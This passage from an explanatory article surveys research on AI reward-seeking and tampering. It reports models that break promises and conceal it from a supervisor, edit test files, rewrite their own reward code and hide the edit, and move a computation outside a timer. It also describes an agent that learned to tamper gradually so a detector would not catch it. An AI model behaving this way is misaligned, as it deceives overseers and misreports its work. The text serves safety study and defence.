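A second experiment replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse.

The model then had to complete a coding assignment that required a file-editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. It could finish the assignment only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so, with about 300 samples in each cell.

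| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high for the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did once it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so it did not learn to lie from the documents. The rate fell sharply when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty. It then nearly always kept its promise, even though it had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished.

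In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the supervisor. In this case, at least, its reasoning covered both the leadership's preference and the grader's. In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, and its beliefs about the grader again mattered much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

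This is a problem for safety tests. A model that is honest because it thinks honesty is being graded would pass an honesty test, but the result would not show how it would behave when it expects a different grader or none.

### Models trained to exploit their tests

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If exploiting tests makes a model more sensitive to graders in general, these models should show larger gaps than the original models.

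Language models did act on what they believed was being scored when Højmark and colleagues tested them on short Python exercises. The gap for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents, rose from 33 points in the original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 in the version that exploited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that the training affected Kimi less deeply.

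The training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something general about satisfying graders. A habit of editing test files can't explain the model's behavior, because the documents did not mention test files, and neither comprehensions nor loops help a program cheat.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python exercises, the gaps favoured the party that each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

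The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that the user-pleasing training had worked least well. But the same result could appear if the documents about the grader were more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the model's aims, so any single gap may be too large. Comparisons between checkpoints are safer because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

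A later checkpoint might still absorb the documents differently, and the late one did mention them more often in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only samples that correctly recalled a preference, the gap with the grader still appeared to grow, but this left few samples from the early checkpoint. They also asked both checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about all four parties, so it had not obviously come to trust those about the grader more than the rest.

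Alternatively, a better programmer may associate coding style more readily with graders than with company leaders. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they have not done so.

The results differed when the preferences were put in the prompt. Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not lean consistently further than the early one, and in several comparisons it leaned less. The researchers attribute this to the late checkpoint's greater tendency to reason about being tested, and they also found it worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers argue for them partly on the grounds that the prompt results contradict what they expected. The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training therefore depends heavily on the document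 method, applied to one training run.

That method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model could just mean that the model didn't believe the documents. The method may also stop working. In the comments on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may not fool more capable models, and thinks developers could probably train even current ones to recognise implanted falsehoods.

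### Anthropic's 2024 study of reward tampering

An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether small kinds of cheating could lead a language model to change its own reward. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. At first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last setting, which the researchers used only for testing, not training, the model had access to what looked like the code for its own reward.

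The model rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

Anthropic set up the experiment to make such behaviour possible by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a scratchpad for reasoning that the model believed nobody would read. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread from flattery to tampering with reward code, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

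Readers of the published transcripts disputed what the 45 cases meant. The user had asked only how many training episodes the model had completed. The reward file gave −10 regardless of what the model wrote, and a second file checked that nobody had changed the reward file. In one transcript, the model deleted the check, set its reward to a million and said that it had completed a million episodes. In another, it changed −10 to −9 to show the user some progress, and openly reported the change.

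One critic argued that the count mixed hostile acts with harmless or confused ones. He also doubted that the file could have been the model's real reward function, because the model had been told that its reward came from a separate preference model. One of the researchers agreed that the paper should have discussed the milder cases and that the setting was confusing. He still objected to the edits, whatever the motive, because the user had asked only for a number.

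If the critic was right about the file, the model changed something labelled as its reward without affecting its training. This resembles covering the screen in the coin game. But an agent pursuing a high reading would be unlikely to accept −9, and a few confused transcripts are weak evidence of a lasting goal.

Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which models trained to exploit their rewards also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. In a 2026 post about security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing such exploitation in training gets harder as models advance.

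### Timers and test files

Models have also falsified measurements during evaluations that testers did not design as traps. In 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program for training language models run faster. As the online summary *Reward Hacking* describes, the model noticed that the program called one function before the timer started. It moved the computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the result.

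Suppose the computation takes 100 seconds and the lookup takes one. The timer still works correctly, but it no longer measures the computation, so it shows one second instead of 100 while the user waits about as long as before.

Developers have reported similar behaviour in other coding tasks. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that leading models faked performance gains on GSO, a set of realistic problems in making software faster, some by exploiting the evaluation's machinery and some by removing features from the software. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, checks whether an agent has edited its test files, runs tests hidden from the agent, and uses a language model to judge the solution. It found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judge recognised clear cases very well, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

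In these cases, the evaluation also counted the false measurement as success, so they resemble the bucket in the tomato garden more than a covered screen beside an accurate counter. Evaluations don't normally update a model, so the timer reading probably brought Claude Mythos Preview no reward. But the model had been asked for a faster program, and it may have been pursuing that request carelessly or dishonestly, without caring about the number itself.

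### Instructions, habits or the score

Gerson and Aditya used a prompt that explicitly asked models for a high score in noughts and crosses, played on a six-by-six board against a very strong opponent, with four in a row to win. A win was worth 10 points, and a loss or draw −1. The model could pay for a hint that gave the best move, or it could tamper with the game.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought hints when each hint took few points off their score, and cheated more as the deduction grew. A winner who buys one hint keeps 3 points if the deduction is 7. If the deduction is 11, the winner ends with −1, the same as a loser, and the models almost never bought a hint.

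A model that cared only about points, and expected its cheating to work, would cheat as soon as a hint reduced its score, because winning by cheating would earn the full 10 points. The models were willing to give up points for hints, which suggests that something else counted against cheating, such as a belief that the user would disapprove or a doubt that it would succeed. Gerson and Aditya do not claim to know which motives the models had. The prompt told the models to set a record, so their interest in points could have come entirely from the instructions.

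Following instructions is a weaker explanation for the experiment with fictional documents. The coding prompts did not ask for a particular style, and the documents presented the wishes of users and leaders as prominently as the grader's. A model that treated everything it had read as an instruction would have had no reason to follow the grader over the users or leaders.

A learned habit is harder to rule out. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide some evidence for one. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, it earned less reward and showed fewer of the behaviours that graders encourage, mostly habits of style and presentation. They saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. In most cases, the model seemed to passively expect grading,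 though it sometimes appeared to act deliberately to satisfy a grader.

The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader would reward, so its behaviour was more flexible than a fixed habit such as "always finish the task". It could still have been following a general rule, "do what the grader rewards", without valuing reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both possibilities as reward-seeking, along with a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal.

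Their experiment also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that pursues a high displayed score. It included cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with other people's, but none where the grader's actual reward differed from the score displayed to the model.

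## Which designs remove the gain from changing the display?

A false reading benefits an agent only if something it cares about depends on the reading. Designers can remove the display, make it a poor guide to reward, change how the agent judges its plans, or collect feedback that the agent can't falsify. Most published designs are for agents whose reward comes from a reading they can falsify. To apply them to the coin game, we sometimes must imagine that the learning algorithm reads the screen instead of the counter.

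### Hiding the score

The simplest design leaves the score out of what the agent perceives during training. How much this hurts performance depends on how much the agent needs the score. For example, the coins in the version of the coin game with fake coins could come in two colours, only one of which moves the counter, with each colour equally likely to be the one that does. The agent has time for five pick-ups. If it can see the screen, it tries one colour and switches if the number stays the same, which earns 4.5 points on average. If it can't, it has to guess and averages 2.5. Michaud and colleagues' Breakout agents also scored lower when they couldn't see the score.

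Other cues may carry the same information as the screen. If only real coins chime, an agent that can't see the screen can still earn 4.5 by listening. Training then rewards close attention to the chime, which may become the new proxy. Language models can often work out what a grader checks from the task itself, so hiding the score from them removes even less information.

Hiding the score from a policy that has already learned to use it is riskier. The policy may play badly, as the Amidar agent did when researchers altered its score, and a policy that pursues a high reading may look for another way to see or change it. Everitt and colleagues are also doubtful about isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

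### Letting the display err

Designers could instead leave the score visible and make it wrong in some training games, so that the agent loses reward by following it. Whether this works depends on whether the agent can tell that the display is wrong.

Suppose that in a share *e* of games with fake coins, the screen counts the fakes instead of the real coins, and the agent has no way to notice. An agent that follows the screen then averages 4.5 in honest games and 0.5 in the others, or

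4.5 − 4*e*

overall. This beats guessing as long as the screen is right more than half the time. Training therefore still favours following the screen, and it favours an agent that uses the screen to find real coins no more than one that simply wants the number to rise. Unnoticeable errors reduce the reward of both by the same amount.

Display errors that the agent can recognise distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that seeks a high final reading. The designers could start some games with a card reading 99 already over the screen, and make all the coins recognisably real. The coin-seeking agent would collect five as usual. The display-seeking agent would already have a high reading and may collect nothing, which would lose it up to five points, compared with only two for covering the screen itself. Training could also correct this agent before it discovers that it can cover the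 screen. Starting with a card reading 0 would be useful too, because the display-seeking agent would spend four steps removing it.

These games must be common enough to matter. If they make up 1 per cent of training and the agent loses five points in each, its average falls by only 0.05 points. The cheese mazes showed that the share needed can differ widely between proxies.

The evidence for this design is indirect. The network that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained on falsified readings learned to discount them, but it had never been trained to pursue high readings. An agent that pursues them might learn only that cards don't count, and still tamper with the screen another way. Designers should therefore vary the false displays and keep at least one kind out of training for testing.

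### Treating the reading as evidence

Another approach changes what a planning agent does with its reward. In value reinforcement learning, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes, the agent uses the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, a rule that gives the value of each state of the world. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will *observe* reward r in state s.
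- C(r | s) is the probability that state s is *really worth* r, given its beliefs about the utility function.

Treating reward as evidence does not by itself remove the gain from tampering. For example, a chess agent might have two hypotheses about what its designers value. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the second. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. That report fits only the second hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good, having falsified the evidence in favor of the goal that is easier to achieve.

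The remedy is to allow only actions that satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Setting the sensor to 1 breaks this rule, because the agent would be certain to observe 1 but thinks a loss has only a 1/3 chance of being worth that much. The agent then judges an honest loss by its current beliefs, as 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way gains nothing by falsifying its reward. It can still learn from what it observes. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

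In the coin game, the rule forbids covering the screen with a card reading 99, because the agent would be sure of seeing 99 but would not believe that three coins are worth 99. The rule might allow a card reading 3 if the agent were certain of collecting three coins, but the agent would gain nothing by putting it up.

In a small simulation, each agent chose one of 20 states, some of which falsified the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that reported the highest reward, 3, whatever the true value. The restricted agent inferred value from two states known to be honest, and under most settings the rule allowed it to choose only honest states.

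The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. The designers also need some situations where they know the reward is accurate, and a set of candidate utility functions that fits the agent's predictions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works when the two sets of beliefs match only approximately, as they would in a neural network.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

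An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. It is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

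In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

| How the parents would answer | Type of learning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each says either with equal probability, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | "Banker" is equally likely from either parent, but if they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal |
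| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask |

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way, there is a one-half chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

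Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the people would have written. In the coin game, designers could tell the agent to collect the colour that an untouched screen would have counted.

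Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent could visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. It stayed uncertain and collected the money, which was worth −0.1 by the correct goal. The agent with the counterfactual goal picked up the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. The researchers had defined the mother's answer as correct, so the second comparison partly reflects that choice.

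The designers have to decide a lot in advance, including the default policy and what counts as asking. An agent can almost certainly rig a process that lets people change its goal while it is running, so this protection conflicts with the ability to correct mistakes later.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find which parts of a system an agent has reason to change. Squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark what it tries to maximise, and circles mark everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. If every path from that thing to a diamond passes through another of the agent's decisions, the agent's only reason to influence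 it is to get better information.

By this rule, a pure reward maximiser in the coin game might wipe dust off the screen but wouldn't cover it. A display-seeking agent wants the reading itself, so it has a direct reason to change the display.

The diagrams also suggest a remedy for an agent that can rewrite its reward function, which is to have it judge every plan by the current function. Suppose an agent can spend four steps changing the value of a coin from 1 point to 50. A standard reward maximiser makes the change, because the three coins it then collects are worth 150 points. Under the current function, that plan is worth only 3 points, while playing honestly is worth 5.

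The grid with rocks, diamonds and tiles that switch the rewards shows how much the details matter. Its reward function initially favours rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square. Everitt and colleagues worked out what ideal agents would do, without training any.

| Agent | What an ideal version does |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward, whatever function supplies it | Makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then delivers both |
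| Uses the present function and allows for how a later change would affect its own actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and delivers rocks |
| Uses the present function and plans as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and delivers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user early, then delivers diamonds |
| Uses the function the user would have set under a safe default policy | Delivers diamonds |

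An agent that protects its present goal also resists correction, so the designers may prefer one that ignores future changes to its goal. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite its reward function if the function rewards only the state of the world and can't affect the world directly. The function can affect the world directly if, for example, others can inspect it and the agent changes it to persuade them that it will cooperate. If the agent takes future changes into account, the function must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent may have a reason to alter the function, because it could learn something from the user's reaction.

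This remedy doesn't prevent false inputs. If the present reward function is "the number on the screen", covering the screen still brings 99. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid in which an agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. They propose two ways to base the reward on more than the latest picture:

- **The agent's history.** The reward function receives every past action and observation, so it can refuse to reward a 99 that appears after the agent covers the screen. In the extreme case it rewards only one exact sequence of moves, but then the designers might as well program those moves.
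- **The agent's beliefs.** The reward function receives the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. An agent that covers the screen may still believe that it has only three coins, and the function rewards three.

Rewarding an agent for its beliefs works only if designers can read those beliefs and the beliefs represent the task accurately. The reward can also go wrong if the agent changes how it encodes its beliefs. If (0.9, 0.1) means "probably five coins" today and "probably three coins" after an update, the same reward function will reward the wrong belief. To prevent this, the agent should plan as if its present model of the world will stay in use. Designers can combine belief-based rewards and this way of planning with a reward function that the agent has no reason to rewrite.

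### Checking one source against another

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are false. In their model, each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the observed reward. One of their examples is a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor.

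The robot can't solve the problem without some limit on which rewards can be false, because either the shower reward or the reward for baking a cake could be false. The researchers prove that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest possible regret. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knew the environment would get.

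Treating the displayed reward as evidence of the true reward doesn't solve the problem. An agent may conclude that a certain reading is the best sign of high true reward, then settle in a state where that reading is false. The researchers prove that this can lead to nearly the maximum regret even when only a few states are corrupt.

Extra sources help because the agent can compare them. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false reports, and each state reports the rewards of both. If both report 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the agent can trust them, since any other pair of rewards would require both states to be wrong. If each state reported only its own reward, three pairs would remain possible. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe. It can also do so by observing the reward from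 more than 2*q* states when at most *q* are corrupt, because most of the reports will then be accurate.

The coin game can use the same majority rule. If covering a screen takes four steps, an agent can cover at most two in a ten-step game, which is enough to control the majority of three screens but not of five. But if the agent finds a switch that changes all five at once, the extra screens no longer help.

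Everitt and colleagues also suggest a fallback for agents with only one source of reward information. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the state with the highest. In a small grid with one tile that showed a false reward, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of only 0.01. A quantilising agent observed about the same reward and earned 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. The method works only if states with a truly high reward greatly outnumber those that falsely show one.

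### Decoupled approval

A designer can also separate the action that might corrupt the feedback from the action the feedback is about. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world for testing such designs. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes or carries the blocks changes the number it will learn from.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a method in which a supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

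1. Draw an action from the policy and carry it out.
2. Draw another action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. Get the supervisor's rating of the query, which the action taken in step 1 may have corrupted.
4. Update the policy's probability of choosing the *query*:

change in parameters = learning rate × rating received × gradient of the log-probability of the query

A simple example shows why this helps. The agent has two actions, playing honestly and covering the screen, and its policy chooses each half the time. The supervisor rates honest play 5 and covering 3. These ratings reach the agent through the screen, and covering it adds 96 to any rating that arrives.

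| Action taken | Rating received for honest play | Rating received for covering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 5 | 3 |
| Covering | 101 | 99 |
| Average | 53 | 51 |

In standard training, the rating is always for the action taken, so covering gets 99 and honest play gets 5. With decoupling, covering raises the ratings of both actions equally, so honest play still rates two points higher.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the query. If covering instead replaces every rating with 99, honest play still has the higher average rating, by 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of covering. This lead disappears only when the agent always covers. The method can fail if tampering raises only the rating for tampering itself. The average rating for covering is then 3 + 96*q*, which exceeds honest play's 5 once *q* is above about 2.1 per cent.

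In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
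| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval for the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained on approval considered only the next rating, so they had no reason to walk across the room to the blocks, but they often tampered with blocks they passed. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The 6 per cent tampering rate for agents with a secure reward suggests that some of the recorded tampering was accidental.

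Uesato and colleagues averaged results over only two training runs for most methods. Their simulated supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so it gave much better ratings than people probably would. A real supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent didn't take, which may be harder than judging results.

### Detecting altered measurements

Designers could also try to detect tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples and tested it on an agent it had not seen before. It caught every episode in which that agent tampered. But when they used the detector to penalise a new agent during training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, alternating between them. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector.

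*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for testing detection when nobody can label the tampering. Each dataset includes several measurements of whether something happened. In a *trusted* set of simple cases, the measurements are always correct. In a harder *untrusted* set, they may all be positive even though the event did not happen, a case called a fake positive.

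One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber tries to steal a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the program has overwritten the other two checks. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent are real positives.

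The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that recognises whether the diamond is still there. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The model can easily learn to recognise the wrong thing, because "the diamond is there" and "all three checks succeed" fit the trusted set equally well. Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. They also wrote the tampering into the data, so the results don't show how well a detector would do against an agent trained to evade it.

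A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), addresses the related problem of detecting outputs that a network produces in an unusual way. It makes many small changes to the network's parameters and records how each affects the network's error on trusted examples and on the output being examined. If the errors rise and fall together, the network is probably using the same internal process for both; otherwise, the output is suspicious.

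Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network behave differently. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a measure of detection, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models whose designers had disguised the models' internal activity. An agent that covers a screen might likewise be using an unusual internal process, but the researchers did not test the method on altered measurements. If the agent had always pursued the reading on the screen, it could be using the same process to cover the screen as to collect coins, in which case the method would find nothing unusual.

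*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to recognise statements that are false in context. It then uses them to detect sabotage by an agent, with a follow-up question after each step. Such a probe might catch an agent that reports a reading as true when it knows the reading is false, but it would be less useful if nobody asked the agent about the reading.

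*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses causal relationships to distinguish a faulty measurement from a real change in how a system works. Suppose the counter in the coin game also opens a door when it reaches 50. If the screen shows 99, the screen is probably wrong if the door is still shut, but something has probably changed the counter if the door has opened. This check would miss an agent that both covered the screen and forced the door open.

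### Reward optimisers and frozen display-seekers

The table separates agents that choose or learn actions for the sake of reward from frozen policies that already want a high reading.

| Design | Agent that optimises reward | Frozen policy that pursues the display |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the score | Doesn't protect the reward itself | Removes the reading, but not the wish for it |
| Letting the display err in training | Teaches it when the display is a poor guide | Too late, unless training resumes |
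| Treating the reading as evidence, or making learning uninfluenceable | Removes the gain if the designers can build the planner this way | Doesn't change the policy's aim |
| Using the present reward function, with rewards for beliefs or histories | Removes the gain under the stated conditions | Doesn't change the policy's aim |
| Adding independent sources | Works while most of the sources stay honest | Helps only if the policy wants the combined reading |
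| Decoupled approval | Removes or reduces the gain during training | Has no effect without further updates |
| Detecting altered measurements | Works as a penalty only if the agent can't evade it | Can stop the policy before or during use |

Designs that change how an agent plans need access to its goal. Designers can specify the goal of an ideal planner, but a policy trained with REINFORCE has no separate place to write one. Everitt and colleagues say their causal analysis concerns only *outer alignment*, which means training on the right objective. Whether the trained network pursues that objective is a separate problem, called *inner alignment*. In the coin game, the counter already provides an accurate reward during training, so a frozen policy that pursues a high number on the screen is a failure of inner alignment.

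Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after good checks prevented tampering during training. For a frozen policy, designers can keep the means of tampering out of reach, monitor the display and refuse to use a policy that fails a test. To change the policy's goal, they would have to resume training, with games in which a high reading and a high reward do not always occur together.
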